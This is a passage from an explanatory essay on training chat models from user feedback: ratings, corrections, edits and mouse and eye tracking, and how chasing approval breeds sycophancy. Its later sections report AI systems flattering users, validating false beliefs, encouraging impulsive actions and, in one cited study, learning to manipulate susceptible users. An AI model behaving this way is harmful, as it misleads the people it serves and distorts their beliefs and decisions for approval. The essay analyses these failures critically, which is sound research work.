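Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and p₀⁺ and p₀⁻ are the same probabilities before training. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) is the logit formula for a choice between two options, and β sets how strongly a change in the probabilities affects the loss. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes 1.39. With a β of 0.1, the loss falls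 to 0.63.

The pair contains the man's first question but not his second message, in which he complained about his manager. If a developer treats the balanced reply as rejected and the sympathetic reply with the letter as preferred, training makes the model more likely to draft a letter for anyone who asks whether to resign, including people with no complaint about their manager.

Liu and colleagues report that rewarding answers that drew praise and suppressing those that drew complaints can make a model worse, so they tried to learn from the content of the complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, either with the user's complaint or from the question alone, to separate the effect of the feedback from that of the stronger model. Training on the answers rewritten with the complaints improved results on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people for testing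 models, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

### Noisy feedback or poor judges

The way researchers compare answers may partly explain that disappointing result. In the LMSYS data, Liu and colleagues used a reward model, a program that scores answers, to compare the stronger model's two versions of each answer. When the reward model was given only the original question, it scored the version that used the feedback higher in 19 per cent of cases. When it was also given the feedback, it did so in 48 per cent.

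Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such judges miss real improvements. They had a model plant errors in 500 good answers, in four ways. In one example, a database command to delete inactive accounts loses its condition and so deletes every account. The model also wrote feedback on each error, in varying detail. The same model and a smaller one then revised the answers with and without this feedback. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 real complaints and had another model check whether each revision dealt with the problem.

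| Share of problems resolved | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

They then selected the cases where only the revision that used feedback had solved the problem, and showed both revisions to a judge model. For the larger model's revisions, the judge preferred the correct one in 54.6 per cent of cases with planted errors and 34 per cent of those with real complaints. The remaining cases include ties. Judges did especially badly on problems that models couldn't solve without help, which makes sense, since a model that doesn't detect the missing condition also won't detect that a revision has restored it.

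The planted errors are good evidence for this. Human annotators mostly agreed with the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed them, with an agreement score of 0.81 on the scale from 0 to 1. For real complaints the score was only 0.24, so the lower half of the table is much less certain. The check also looked at whether the revision followed the feedback, which favours a model that has read it. The model that made each planted error also wrote the feedback on it, so that feedback was always about a real mistake. The experiment therefore shows that accurate feedback is useful, but it didn't measure how much real feedback is accurate.

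Real feedback may also apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used another model to filter the feedback and kept only the 47.9 per cent that it classified as containing something that would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A reviewer checked a sample of these classifications and agreed with 86 per cent of them. Training on all of the feedback would teach the assistant, in about half the cases, to give everyone what one user asked for.

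### Deciding what to learn from a correction

Two training methods published in 2026 try to make this selection automatically. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) begins with the problem of feedback that differs greatly from what a model would have predicted. Such feedback may contain something the model needs to learn, or it may be a user's mistake. The model can't distinguish the two because the feedback lies outside what it has learned.

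The UNO method turns each user complaint into rules for a better answer, such as "use non-technical language", and builds a training pair from them. It groups similar questions and rules. The model also predicts rules for each question without seeing the feedback, and a second model measures how far these predictions are from the rules drawn from the complaints. If the average gap in a group is small, UNO trains the model on the pairs with DPO and keeps the result if a judge finds that the answers have improved. Otherwise it trains a separate critic to predict what users would complain about, and the original model writes a draft and revises it using the critic's comments.

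The researchers tested UNO on MemoryBench, where a language model simulates a user who comments on answers. The table shows scores for Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on questions that weren't in the training logs.

| Length of question and answer | Before training | DPO on all the pairs | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, long answer | 74.4 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| Short question, short answer | 72.4 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
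| Long question, long answer | 63.4 | 61.7 | 64.2 |
| Long question, short answer | 46.9 | 47.1 | 50.0 |

DPO alone made the model worse in two of the four rows. It made phi-4, a larger model from Microsoft, worse in three. On long questions with short answers, phi-4's score fell from 46.5 to 32.6 with DPO alone and rose to 52.6 with UNO. Wang and colleagues also compared UNO with systems that store old conversations and look them up when a similar question arrives. These systems also often scored below the untrained model. The full version of UNO takes 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to answer as the original model because it sometimes writes a draft and revises it.

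The gap that UNO measures is how far the feedback departs from what the model would predict, not whether the user is right. A model can easily predict that people like to hear they are right, so UNO could treat a demand for more agreement as safe feedback.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorts feedback by its relation to the original request. Its method, SLIFT, splits a message into parts and gives each part one of three labels. A "fix" is something every valid answer must have, such as a correct date. A "spec" is a refinement that only some valid answers have, such as an analogy with cooking. A "null" is anything that gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as an unrelated request for a poem. In the resignation example, a correction of the notice period would be a fix, a request for a warmer tone a spec, and the later question about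 a recipe a null.

SLIFT learns fixes and specs in separate small add-ons to the model. For fixes, it trains the first add-on so that the model answers without the feedback the way the original model would answer with it. For specs, it trains the second add-on to suggest a change to a finished answer or leave it as is. Keeping the two separate prevents one user's preference, such as a taste for cooking analogies, from becoming the default for everyone.

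On MemoryBench, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while DPO lowered it to 47.8. These scores aren't comparable with UNO's because the two experiments used different simulated users. SLIFT relied partly on training examples in which the right decision was to leave an answer alone. In an instruction-following test with Mistral's Ministral3-14B, the full method scored 69.7 per cent. Without those examples, it scored 57.6, well below the original model's 65.9.

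Simulated users make this kind of learning look easier than it is. Li and colleagues had another model judge whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated feedback met all their criteria in 97.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 50.4 per cent for feedback from real conversations. Most of the difference remained when they compared similar kinds of task.

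The gains from real conversations were correspondingly smaller. After training on WildFB, a selection of feedback from WildChat, Ministral3-14B gained 3.8 percentage points on following instructions and 2.5 on a test of open-ended answers. Its win rate against the answers in the original logs rose by only 1.1 points. UNO also outperformed its competitors on WildFB. In both studies, however, a model trained on signs of satisfaction in chat logs scored the WildFB comparisons. A higher score there means that users would probably approve of the answer, which is evidence that it benefits them only if people approve of what helps them.

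### Learning from edits

When a user edits an assistant's draft, the developer sees a version the user considers better. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that one edit provides three kinds of training data. The edited text is an example to imitate. The draft and the edited text form a pair in which the edited text is preferred. The amount of editing is a penalty that the assistant should reduce. If the user changes 20 words in a 200-word letter, the penalty is about 0.1, the fraction of the letter that was changed.

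Which of these works best depends on how thoroughly people edit. Imitation works well if users keep editing until the text is right. If they fix one thing and send the rest unchanged, the model learns to produce half-corrected drafts. Training on pairs requires only that the edited version is better than the draft, so unfinished edits should harm it less.

The researchers tested this with language models playing the users. Each simulated user had a hidden list of preferences for a kind of article, such as "brief" or "question answering style". Thorough users edited to satisfy every preference on the list, while casual users edited for only some of them. After training, the assistant did 200 new tasks for thorough users. The table shows how much these users had to edit, so lower numbers are better.

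| Method | Summaries, trained on thorough edits | Summaries, trained on casual edits | Emails, trained on thorough edits | Emails, trained on casual edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

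As expected, imitation did much worse for summaries when the training edits were casual. But preference pairs did worse than no training in the first column, even though the edits were thorough. Using both kinds of data together gave the best summaries but hardly improved emails after casual edits. The last method keeps all the trained models and gradually favours whichever leads to the least editing. It was never the best method, but its worst-case shortfall was the smallest. The main trends held when a different language model played the user at test time.

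Real people may not always edit towards their preferences, as simulated users do. Misra and colleagues assume in their mathematical analysis that users are more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse. But a user might make a letter angrier at midnight and wish the next day that he had kept the assistant's draft. People also leave poor sentences alone when they are in a hurry, and they often copy a text into another program before editing it, where the assistant's log can't record the changes. Misra and colleagues leave a test with real people to future work.

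An edit is also better evidence of which wording a user prefers than of whether the text was worth writing. If the man deletes one sentence from the resignation letter and keeps the rest, he probably prefers the shorter version, but his edit is poor evidence that he should resign.

### Mouse and eye movements

Most people neither edit an answer nor rate it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 1 to 3 per cent of users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Chang and colleagues tested whether mouse and eye movements could supply the missing feedback. They paid 59 online workers to ask language models about topics from Wikipedia, and about ten times a second they recorded the mouse position and a webcam estimate of where the worker was looking. In 695 comparisons, the worker saw two answers side by side and chose the better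 one.

Models that read only the question and the two answers predicted this choice correctly about 55 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. A model that used the mouse and eye data reached 64 per cent. It reached 63 per cent without the eye data and 61 per cent without the mouse data. The most useful clues included how long people spent on each answer and how far they read. Mouse data helped most with long answers, because people had to move the mouse to the text to scroll.

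The 64 per cent figure is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. The version that used every measurement avoided this selection and scored 61 per cent.

They then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers from 1 to 10. Training with the mouse-based predictions raised the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for predictions from the text alone. Adding the eye data reduced the gain to 0.19, so better prediction of people's choices didn't lead to better answers. The workers' own stated choices gave a gain of only 0.11, but that comparison isn't quite fair, because the predictions included confidence levels that the training could use and the stated choices didn't. Human raters judged the model trained on mouse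 and eye data significantly better than before on overall quality, but they rated answers to only 30 questions and didn't rate the version with the 0.35 gain.

Reading time has the same weakness as watch time. A person may reread a paragraph because it is excellent or because it makes no sense, and someone anxious about an illness may linger on the most frightening sentence. People in this experiment spent longer on answers they liked, but they were comparing short texts on topics they had picked. Chang and colleagues also warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent. Mouse tracking is the more immediate concern because it doesn't need a camera.

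### When people approve of answers that don't help them

All of these methods try to predict or increase the user's approval. Pursuing approval can make a model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had this effect. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

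OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It considered these ratings generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem the ratings caused.

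OpenAI's pre-launch tests didn't stop the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judged those user trials partly by thumbs ratings and patterns of use. If a model has learned to earn approval, a test that measures approval will count that as an improvement. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch specifically measured sycophancy.

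Experiments confirm that people tend to like agreeable answers even when the effects are questionable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments, 1,604 participants read or received either sycophantic or less agreeable answers about conflicts with others. In one experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model.

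Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer going by either ratings or return visits would have chosen the sycophantic model. The experiments measured what people intended to do and didn't follow what happened to their relationships. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, but a model that always takes the user's side can't help them find out whether they were.

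Training on approval can make this worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), models trained on simulated user feedback learned to manipulate susceptible users.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's developer, Anthropic, used an automated, privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote a complete message to the user's partner, which the user seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were much more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

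Users rated conversations more favourably when the potential for such distortion was higher. The distortion may not have caused the higher ratings, because people may be especially grateful for any help with a personal crisis. Few people leave ratings, and those who do may not be typical. The researchers also classified conversations by what could happen to users, and they couldn't follow users afterwards.

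Users gave lower ratings than usual when the conversation suggested that they had already acted on the assistant's words or judgement against their own values. Some of them wrote that they regretted a message they had sent. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. Ratings can therefore reflect some harms that users have noticed, but not a mistaken belief that they still hold.

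### What stated goals and corrections add

One could reply that these findings mostly concern ratings, and that conversations contain much better evidence. A thumbs-up is about as informative as a click, but a user who writes that a command would delete every account has identified the error and shown how to fix it. Developers could give such corrections more weight than praise, and compare each answer with the goal the user stated at the start.

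For tasks with a checkable result, the evidence supports this reply. Feedback about planted errors nearly doubled the smaller model's success rate. People using a recipe, a spreadsheet or a program also often find out within minutes whether an answer works. SLIFT's results suggest that corrections can teach a model something that helps other users, as long as the method separates errors from personal wishes. The benefit from real conversations has been modest so far, and Liu and colleagues found none on longer questions.

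The reply is much weaker for personal advice. People correct the mistakes they notice, and those who are told they are right seldom object. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study could have told the model that it was being too kind, but they trusted it more. When people do correct the assistant, they may be asking it to agree with them. In that case, giving corrections more weight would teach the model to give in to people who argue.

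A user's stated goal can help where corrections don't. The man began by asking whether to resign before finding another job, and the letter he praised three minutes later didn't answer that question. A developer could notice this by comparing the letter with his first message, but not from the thumbs-up alone. The comparison can't show whether he made the decision himself in those three minutes or the assistant made it for him. The assistant could ask him whether he has decided before it drafts the letter, or ask him a week later whether he was glad to have it.
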